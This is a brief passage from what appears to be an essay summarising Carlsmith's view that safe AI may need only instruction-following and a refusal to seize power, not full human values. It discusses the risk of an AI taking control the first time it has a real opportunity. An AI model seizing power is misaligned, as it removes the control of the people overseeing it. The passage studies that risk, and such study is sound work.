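Carlsmith also suggests aiming for something less demanding than the full set of human values. An AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power could have somewhat strange motives and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be useful without processing images exactly as people do. Developers would have less to instil, but the shift would remain, because the refusal would still have to hold the first time a system had a real opportunity to take control.
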